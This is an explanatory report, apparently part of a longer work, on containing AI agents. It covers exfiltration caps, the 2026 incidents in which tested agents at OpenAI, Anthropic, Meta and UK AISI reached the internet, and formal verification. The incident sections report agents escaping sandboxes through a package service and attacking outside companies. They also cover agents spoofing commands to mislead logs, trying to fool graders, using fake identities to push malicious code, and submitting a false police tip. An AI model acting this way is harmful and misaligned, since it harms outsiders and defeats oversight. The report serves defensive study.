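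A working cap guarantees only that no more than a certain amount of data leaves in a given time. It can't guarantee that the weights stay inside, because a patient, undetected attacker will eventually get all of them. The theft has to be detected and stopped before then, and detection is a best-effort safeguard. The cap allows more time for detection and makes it easier, since a large transfer stands out more when the normal flow is small. Anthropic expects to reduce the limits until stealing the weights before detection is very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise broken deep into its systems. It may eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, according to its longer report.

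### What fits under the cap

A cap offers almost no protection to small secrets. In Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt, Claude sent out a file of cloud credentials. Such a file might be 200 bytes (1,600 bits), which would take less than two milliseconds to send at one megabit per second. To make that theft take 93 days too, a defender would have to set the cap at one bit every 83 minutes, and an agent would then need more than 11 hours to send one letter of text.

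The credentials are small, but whoever holds them can log in from elsewhere and copy a customer database through a connection that the cap doesn't cover.

A message can be harmful without containing a secret. An agent can delete a database, approve a payment or attack another company's server with a short command. The harm depends on what the recipient does with the message, so a limit on volume may not prevent it. For example, a supplier who receives the 16-byte message "Cancel the order" from the company's own email address will probably do so.

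## How isolated test environments failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models they were testing had also targeted outsiders. All the tests measured hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had run the models without the classifiers that guard the released products, so that they could measure the models' full abilities, which left the test environment to contain whatever the models tried.

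### A service that could reach the internet

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, each agent ran in a container with ordinary tools such as a shell, and had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI wanted the agents to be able to install software packages, as programmers constantly do, so it let them connect to Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own servers.

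OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" when it first disclosed the incident on July 21. That was a fair description of the connections an agent could open directly, but Artifactory had internet access and fetched what agents requested. The claim that no agent could reach the internet therefore held only if Artifactory did nothing but fetch packages, which made Artifactory part of the trusted computing base.

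OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from each other. But it had given many of them the same Artifactory login, which they could use to store files that other agents would find. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

### Warnings from May onwards

On May 8, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, until they had a working message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

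On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

The agents kept going for another week, and late on July 4 their activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders investigating on July 5 found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about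 the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had described it in June.

The repairs worked briefly. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory service failed. But just after midnight UTC on July 8, when the rebuilt service had been running for less than two days, an agent reached a public bug-tracking site.

OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but its report describes four previously unknown ones in Artifactory that agents exploited in less than three weeks.

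| Date | What the flaw let agents do |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Become administrators of Artifactory |
| July 8 | Send requests to the public internet through it |
| July 9 | Replace a trusted container image in its store with their own |
| July 13 | Run code on it and steal the key that signs administrator logins |

The substituted image could have given an agent control of any machine that ran it. OpenAI found no evidence that one did.

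### Seven hundred agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence on the scale of the attack. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the new message board that agents set up on July 8, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

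These numbers are approximate because the investigators didn't have every message and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700.

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens left in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face's servers processed datasets, first to read passwords and keys and then to run their own commands. They got from one of these servers' worker programs to administrator access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. By July 13 they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release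 did most of this, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, did the rest.

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about why several hundred agents attacked a company. OpenAI reports that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the secret string that counts as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a string obtained that way, so they looked for a way to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer never made that check.

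Broken tasks probably contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. It didn't suspect its own agents until July 20, after following up on an alert about unusual activity in its systems on July 19.

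### Which of OpenAI's controls held

On July 9, an agent gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as a deterministic safeguard should. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to reach.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Block on direct internet connections | Held against an agent with administrator rights in its virtual machine |
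| Artifactory as the only source of packages | Failed repeatedly through unknown flaws |
| Separation of agents from each other | Failed without any flaw |
| Sandbox inside a virtual machine | At least two agents took control of the virtual machine |
| Alerts | Raised on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but the run continued after the first |

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also broke out of a container and took over the machine running it. The agents were capable of finding unknown flaws, but for this they used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that had not been patched.

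Agents also interfered with the record of their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful spoofing, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. But an accurate log of a command can still mislead an investigator if the agent has changed what the command does.

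Besides the classifiers, OpenAI had left out its usual system prompts and the model that reviews risky actions in its products. In preliminary experiments afterwards, adding the system prompt and software from its coding product cut models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of the previous level. With tens of thousands of agents running, even that reduction could have left a few attacking, since 1% of 700 is seven. However, seven agents might never have organised an attack on this scale.

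### A connection nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and within a day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

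All three happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
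|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's credentials to get further into its systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
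| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by the models to escape the test environment. The attacks took little skill, relying on weak passwords and other basic security flaws, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed being attacked.

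Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 include runs in which Claude never got online, so this rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack someone once it is online. Anthropic reported in September that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. This brought the number of runs involved in incidents to seven. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

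### How the models explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers it reached showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them.

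By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted that it might do more harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the proof of this was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning about evidence and their willingness to do harm to finish a task.

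The new experiments also weakened the July account's most encouraging suggestion, that newer models behave better. Only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain than its record suggests, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

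A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident also provided evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models attacked only after saying that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. In any case, 30% is far too high to rely on the model instead of a network block.

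The wording of the prompts also made the failures worse. "You have no internet access" describes the environment, so a model that finds a working connection can treat either the statement as false or the connection as fake. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as rules, such as "Do not access the internet", which still apply if the connection turns out to be real.

### An unknown flaw and a missing boundary

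Both test environments were supposed to guarantee that an agent couldn't reach the internet. The guarantee relied on two assumptions, that the network blocked every direct connection to the internet and that no permitted service passed on the agent's requests. At OpenAI, the network blocked direct connections, but a permitted service passed requests on. In Irregular's tests, the network didn't block direct connections.

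Anyone could have found Irregular's mistake in seconds by trying to load a website from inside the test machine before the run. The same check at OpenAI would have missed the weakness, because the network did refuse direct connections. Someone would have had to attack Artifactory with about as much skill and persistence as the agents did to find it. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by installing packages in advance and closing the service before the agents started, though some tasks would then have been harder to run.

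Anthropic stressed in July that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas its own had used an open path. The comparison is accurate and makes OpenAI's agents look more dangerous, but it doesn't make Anthropic's environment look any safer. Anthropic's models never faced a working boundary in these tests, so the incidents don't show whether they would have tried to get past one.

### One contractor's mistake at three companies

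Irregular also tests models for other developers. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet in Irregular's tests too. One had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target, as Opus 4.7 had done.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The same article cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's systems. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model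 hadn't escaped from a sandbox.

In the letter, the senator questions Meta's own sandboxing, but Irregular's account points to a different weakness. Three competing developers each relied on the same contractor to set up a boundary, and the incidents suggest that none of them checked it well enough.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking challenge on simulated networks, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of the challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations.

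In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When people challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

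Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%) were affected. Part of the problem was again that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some correctly prepared runs.

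No agent tried to break out of the institute's virtual machines or attack its systems, but the agents still affected a software maintainer elsewhere on the internet. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but it included no rules for using the internet.

On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. The institute stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had started on July 25.

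### Forms, fees and a false police tip

Anthropic kept finding smaller cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups into four types. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

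The best-known incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model made up a sighting and submitted it on July 18. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. The police marked the tip as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

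No sandbox failed in this case either. Anthropic had given the model live internet access, and the network traffic from submitting a false tip looks the same as that from any other form. A rule limiting which sites the model could reach would have stopped the tip only if it excluded the police website, and nobody would have thought to exclude that site when the pages were random.

### What the companies changed

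On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and it soon removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run code. On July 25, it stopped all use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with network controls both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits, because it concluded that it should not rely on any single control.

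OpenAI will also instruct its responders to pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on June 27, since the responders already knew that the alert was real.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger sandboxes, and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of its recent internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

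Anthropic also asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. By default, the test machine may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. This check would have caught Irregular's mistake. Testers should also ask the model to try to break out under close supervision, which might have exposed a flaw like the ones in Artifactory. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, so that agents have less reason to look for one elsewhere.

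These rules still allow internet access for some tests, and Anthropic kept using live access internally until the October findings. Anthropic then turned it off for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The UK institute no longer grants internet access by default and requires its staff to justify each exception.

OpenAI hasn't removed every indirect route. Its high-risk agents are still allowed to use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages if their work requires it. This is much narrower than live access, but the guarantee again depends on one shared service doing only what OpenAI intended. In May, agents used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for reaching other sites.

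## Software proved to meet its specification

OpenAI's engineers rebuilt Artifactory after agents broke into it, and less than two days later an agent got out through a previously unknown flaw. Such repairs can go on for years because nobody can tell how many flaws remain. Formal verification is an alternative for some software. It produces a machine-checked proof that, for every input, the program meets a written specification.

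### Proving a payment limit

A company that wants to cap an agent's total spending, not just each payment, could specify that the payments sent never add up to more than $5,000. The program below keeps a running total, and x is the number of dollars the agent asks to pay.

```
spent = 0

pay(x):
    if spent + x <= 5000:
        spent = spent + x
        send(x)
```

Testing can't show that the total always stays within the limit, because an agent could make any number of requests in any order. A proof takes two steps. First, the total is 0 before any requests, which is within the limit. Second, if the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program either refuses the request and leaves the total unchanged or has just checked that the new total is at most 5,000. The limit therefore holds after any number of requests.

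A proof that real software meets its specification can be hundreds of thousands of lines long, so a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are well-known examples.

The proof above assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. Many programs store a number in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. A sum above that typically wraps around to a negative number. If the company has spent $4,000 and an agent asks for $2,147,483,000, the sum becomes −2,147,480,296. That is less than 5,000, so the program pays. An engineer who tried to prove the limit for 32-bit numbers would be unable to complete this step and would find the bug. Changing the test to "x <= 5000 - spent" fixes it.

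The proof also assumes that x is never negative. A request for −$10,000 would lower the total and make room for another $10,000 of real payments. A program that never paid anybody would also meet the specification, so the company should add that the program must pay every request that fits within the limit. The specification would still not restrict who gets the money.

### What seL4's proofs establish

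The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4, a microkernel that does only a few basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. File systems and most drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Its developers finished the first full proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the project needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, ten million lines of Linux would take about 23,000 person-years.

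The seL4 project has built a chain of proofs from its specification down to its code. One shows that under the specification, no program can read or change another's data, or interfere with its resources, without permission. The next shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For one processor, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C, which removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct, as an early paper, *seL4*, had to.

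The isolation also depends on the system's configuration. If an administrator lets one program write to another's memory, the kernel will allow it, as the specification requires. Anthropic's Cowork had a similar problem on Macs, where the hypervisor worked but Anthropic had shared too many of the user's files with the virtual machine.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else could go wrong. The proofs take for granted about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on Arm processors, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, which people have reviewed by hand. They also assume that the hardware works as described.

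A more practical worry is that some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. A network card can do this to save time when storing incoming data. If its driver gives it the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel, and the processor's memory checks won't stop it. The proofs therefore assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so in practice somebody has to verify their drivers too.

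The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing. Sison (2026) describes work to extend seL4's proofs to these leaks, but software alone can't prevent them all. Earlier research found that the Intel-compatible and Arm processors it examined gave the kernel no way to clear some of the traces that one program leaves for another to measure, so some timing channels on those processors were impossible to close.

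### Which versions of seL4 are covered

A buyer who reads that seL4 is "verified" also needs to know which seL4. seL4's *Verified Configurations* gives the details, which the table simplifies.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, on the Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, on three other boards | Yes | No | No |
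| 64-bit Arm, as a hypervisor | Yes | Integrity proof in progress | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except a shortcut for common messages (proof in progress) | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Yes, except a shortcut for common messages | No | No |

None of these proofs covers start-up or the hardware that can restrict where devices write. The versions of seL4 that use several processor cores, or Intel's support for virtual machines, are also unverified. Companies typically run agents on cloud servers with many-core processors, often made by Intel or AMD, and the seL4 team has not proved the isolation that a sandbox would need on those machines.

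The project reports no functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including the start-up code. The developers compiled this record themselves, but a lack of testing is unlikely to explain the contrast, since they run hundreds of tests on every code change and people have used the kernel for more than a decade.

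### Where verified software has failed

Verified software has tended to fail outside the part with the proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of the same program behave differently, at least one compiler has made a mistake. The team found more than 325 bugs this way. One compiler, CompCert, has a proof that its output behaves like the original program. The team found errors in the unproved part of CompCert that reads the source code, but none in the proved middle part after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle part.

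*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on it, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Left out a guarantee that users would expect |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make the tools accept an incorrect program; one stopped verification from running |
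| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Mostly crashed servers or returned wrong data |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

One server was written as if reading from the network would always return a whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request had arrived. The proof correctly described what the verified code would do with a complete request, but the unverified code in front of it didn't always deliver one.

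The faulty parts were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base, so people can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unverified parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. All three systems were research prototypes, so the numbers may not carry over to commercial software. Still, the team looked for errors in the protocols for more than eight months and found none, though protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

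*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a similar test in 2026. Ten AI agents had written a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. kirancodes set a Claude agent to attack it by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs. After 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

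One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is a weak guarantee, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send one made in some other way. The agents proved other theorems too, but a user would have to read them all to know what "correct" means for lean-zip.

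Proof assistants have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq), meaning a bug that could let somebody prove a false statement. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger one by accident, but an agent rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find one, just as other agents have learned to fool their graders. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written program makes this much harder, and Isabelle supports such checks.

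### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has applied this kind of proof in a commercial cloud, to the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that runs beneath the AWS hypervisor on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the program controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can't touch customers' data directly and has to go through the engine, a design very close to Anderson's reference monitor. If the engine works, an attacker who takes over another part of the hypervisor still can't read another customer's memory.

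AWS's engineers used Isabelle to prove that the engine follows its specification and that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and have since grown to 330,000.

The proofs for AWS's Nitro hypervisor cover only part of one component, the Isolation Engine, although Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Mulligan's announcement says that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". According to a 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proofs cover power management, some of the error handling and the main requests for managing virtual machines. They do not yet cover device management or the delivery of device signals to the guest. This gap matters because hypervisors have often failed in their handling of devices.

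The proofs assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Customers can't assess the theorems without reading them, so AWS's plan to let third parties inspect the code and proofs would help. Even a complete proof would show only that the software keeps customers' virtual machines apart. An agent inside one of those machines could still email the customer file to anyone its network settings allow.

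### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

The proofs of seL4 and the Nitro engine both required specialists and years of preparation. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough.

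Anthropic and Theorem based their specifications on existing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library and reports any crash. The specification requires that no input can make the test crash, which is stronger than finding no crash among the inputs tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 tests, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no memory errors or failed checks. Rocq checked the proofs.

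According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, the proofs total about 180 million lines, or 900 times as many as seL4's. That comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because "doesn't crash" is a much weaker specification than "does exactly what it should", and automatically written proofs about machine code can be very long. Even so, nobody would have paid people to write these proofs.

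Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. No valid proof can exist for a program that crashes, so Claude had to patch such programs first, and the guarantee covers only the patched versions.

### What a size limit leaves open

The proofs cover all of the roughly 2⁵¹²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different inputs below the 64 MB limit, and an application that uses one of these libraries can refuse larger files with a single comparison. Without that check, the limit matters, because some memory errors appear only when a file is large enough to make a 32-bit length wrap around, as the total did in the payment program.

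The other conditions are harder to meet. The proofs apply only if a program does one thing at a time, which many servers don't. Suppose the payment program has spent $3,000 and receives two requests for $2,000 at the same moment. The program could check the old total for both requests before updating it, and the company would spend $7,000 in all. The proof would still be correct for requests that arrive one by one.

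The proofs also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and rely on a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, for which the compiled code is different. An application may also call functions that the fuzz test doesn't, or call them in a different order. And a library could misread every date in a file without crashing.

People who want proof of more than the absence of crashes have to write the specifications. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes this for parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. Agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. The proofs show that these parts are memory-safe and that, if they finish running, their results match the team's model. The work also exposed a case where the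 C language doesn't define what the code should do.

In 2024, a developer discovered that somebody had hidden a backdoor in that library's test files and build scripts. A proof about the C source code would have remained true, because the malicious code was added to the program later, during the build.

### What cheap proofs change

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper, and argued that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. An untrusted model can therefore do nearly all the work without becoming part of the trusted computing base. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one. Proof checkers occasionally have bugs, which justifies adding a second check but not returning to unverified code.

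Proofs that take less work also make it easier to meet the hardest of Anderson's three conditions, that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. Network proxies and package services like Artifactory were too big and changed too often to justify years of specialist work. If agents can update the proofs whenever the code changes, engineers could verify much more of the software around an agent. For example, a proof that KVM keeps guests apart would rule out flaws like Januscape.

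Proving that software meets its specification would not have prevented many of the failures that involved no software bug. Cowork's allowlist was working as written when it let files out through Anthropic's own address. Irregular's test machines were connected to the internet because of how they were configured, and a verified network driver would still have carried the agents' traffic.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and accurate models of the software. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with this, but the failures found by Fonseca's team also support the argument. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to translate some of the company's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of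 fixes. This is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the proofs are about the translation, which may differ from the original, and Opus 5.5 may have chosen theorems that were easy to prove.

Somebody therefore has to read the specification, which gets harder as programs do more. One sentence is enough to specify the payment limit, but a full specification for a web browser might be so long that it had errors of its own.

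### Why "harmless" can't be a specification

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks were small, with 300 artificial neurons each. One property was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no conflict" stays on the correct side of a fixed threshold. The team could write this property as a formula because distance, speed and score are all numbers.

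Large language models are much bigger, which would make any such proof very difficult. Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out, because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A more basic problem is that nobody knows what formula to prove. A specification can mention only things that have a mathematical description, such as the model's input and output tokens. Whether "take two tablets" is harmless depends on the tablets and the patient, and neither is among the model's inputs.

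A developer could define "harmless" output as output that a certain classifier gives a low score, but software proved to meet that definition could still produce harmful output that the classifier scores low by mistake. A ban on one exact sentence is just as precise, but it wouldn't block a paraphrase.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove things about an AI's effects without first understanding its weights. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI's behaviour will meet the specification, or the chance of a violation is below some limit. The proof can be about a plan or program that the AI produces, which may be far simpler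 than the AI.

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir that contains 80 million cubic metres of water and can hold 100 million. According to the world model, at most 5 million flow in each hour. The AI proposes releasing 3 million an hour for the next eight hours. The reservoir will then contain at most

80 + 8 × (5 − 3) = 96 million cubic metres,

so the verifier accepts the plan. It doesn't matter how the AI came up with it, or whether the AI is trustworthy.

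Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. If a storm brings 6 million cubic metres an hour, the reservoir will need to hold 104 million and will overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting what it might do in a human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models enough before it becomes dangerous. A guarantee about a physical machine lapses if somebody alters the machine, so inspectors would have to keep returning.

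Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the framework doesn't promise certainty about the physical world. Its guarantees are relative to a model, which has to be good enough for the task but doesn't have to be complete. Engineers already work this way. The reservoir's owner could assume an inflow of 7 million cubic metres an hour, more than any recorded storm has produced, and reject any plan that would let the reservoir overflow at that rate.

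Both sides are right about different tasks. A cautious model of a reservoir is feasible because only a few quantities matter, and people have measured them for decades. No comparable model exists for an assistant that talks to millions of people. The 123 libraries support the optimists on how much work proofs take, but they are software, whose behaviour people can describe exactly, so they are weak evidence against Dickson's doubts about modelling bodies or societies.

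Safety margins also work better against weather than against a capable agent, because the weather doesn't depend on what the verifier's model leaves out. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one the verifier will accept may settle on one that passes only because the model is wrong. OpenAI's test environment relied on a similarly simple model, in which Artifactory only fetched packages, but the agents kept finding requests that made it do other things.

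## What several safeguards together buy

None of these safeguards is enough alone, so developers combine them. This approach, called defence in depth, aims to prevent any single failure from causing harm. How well it works depends largely on how often the safeguards fail together.

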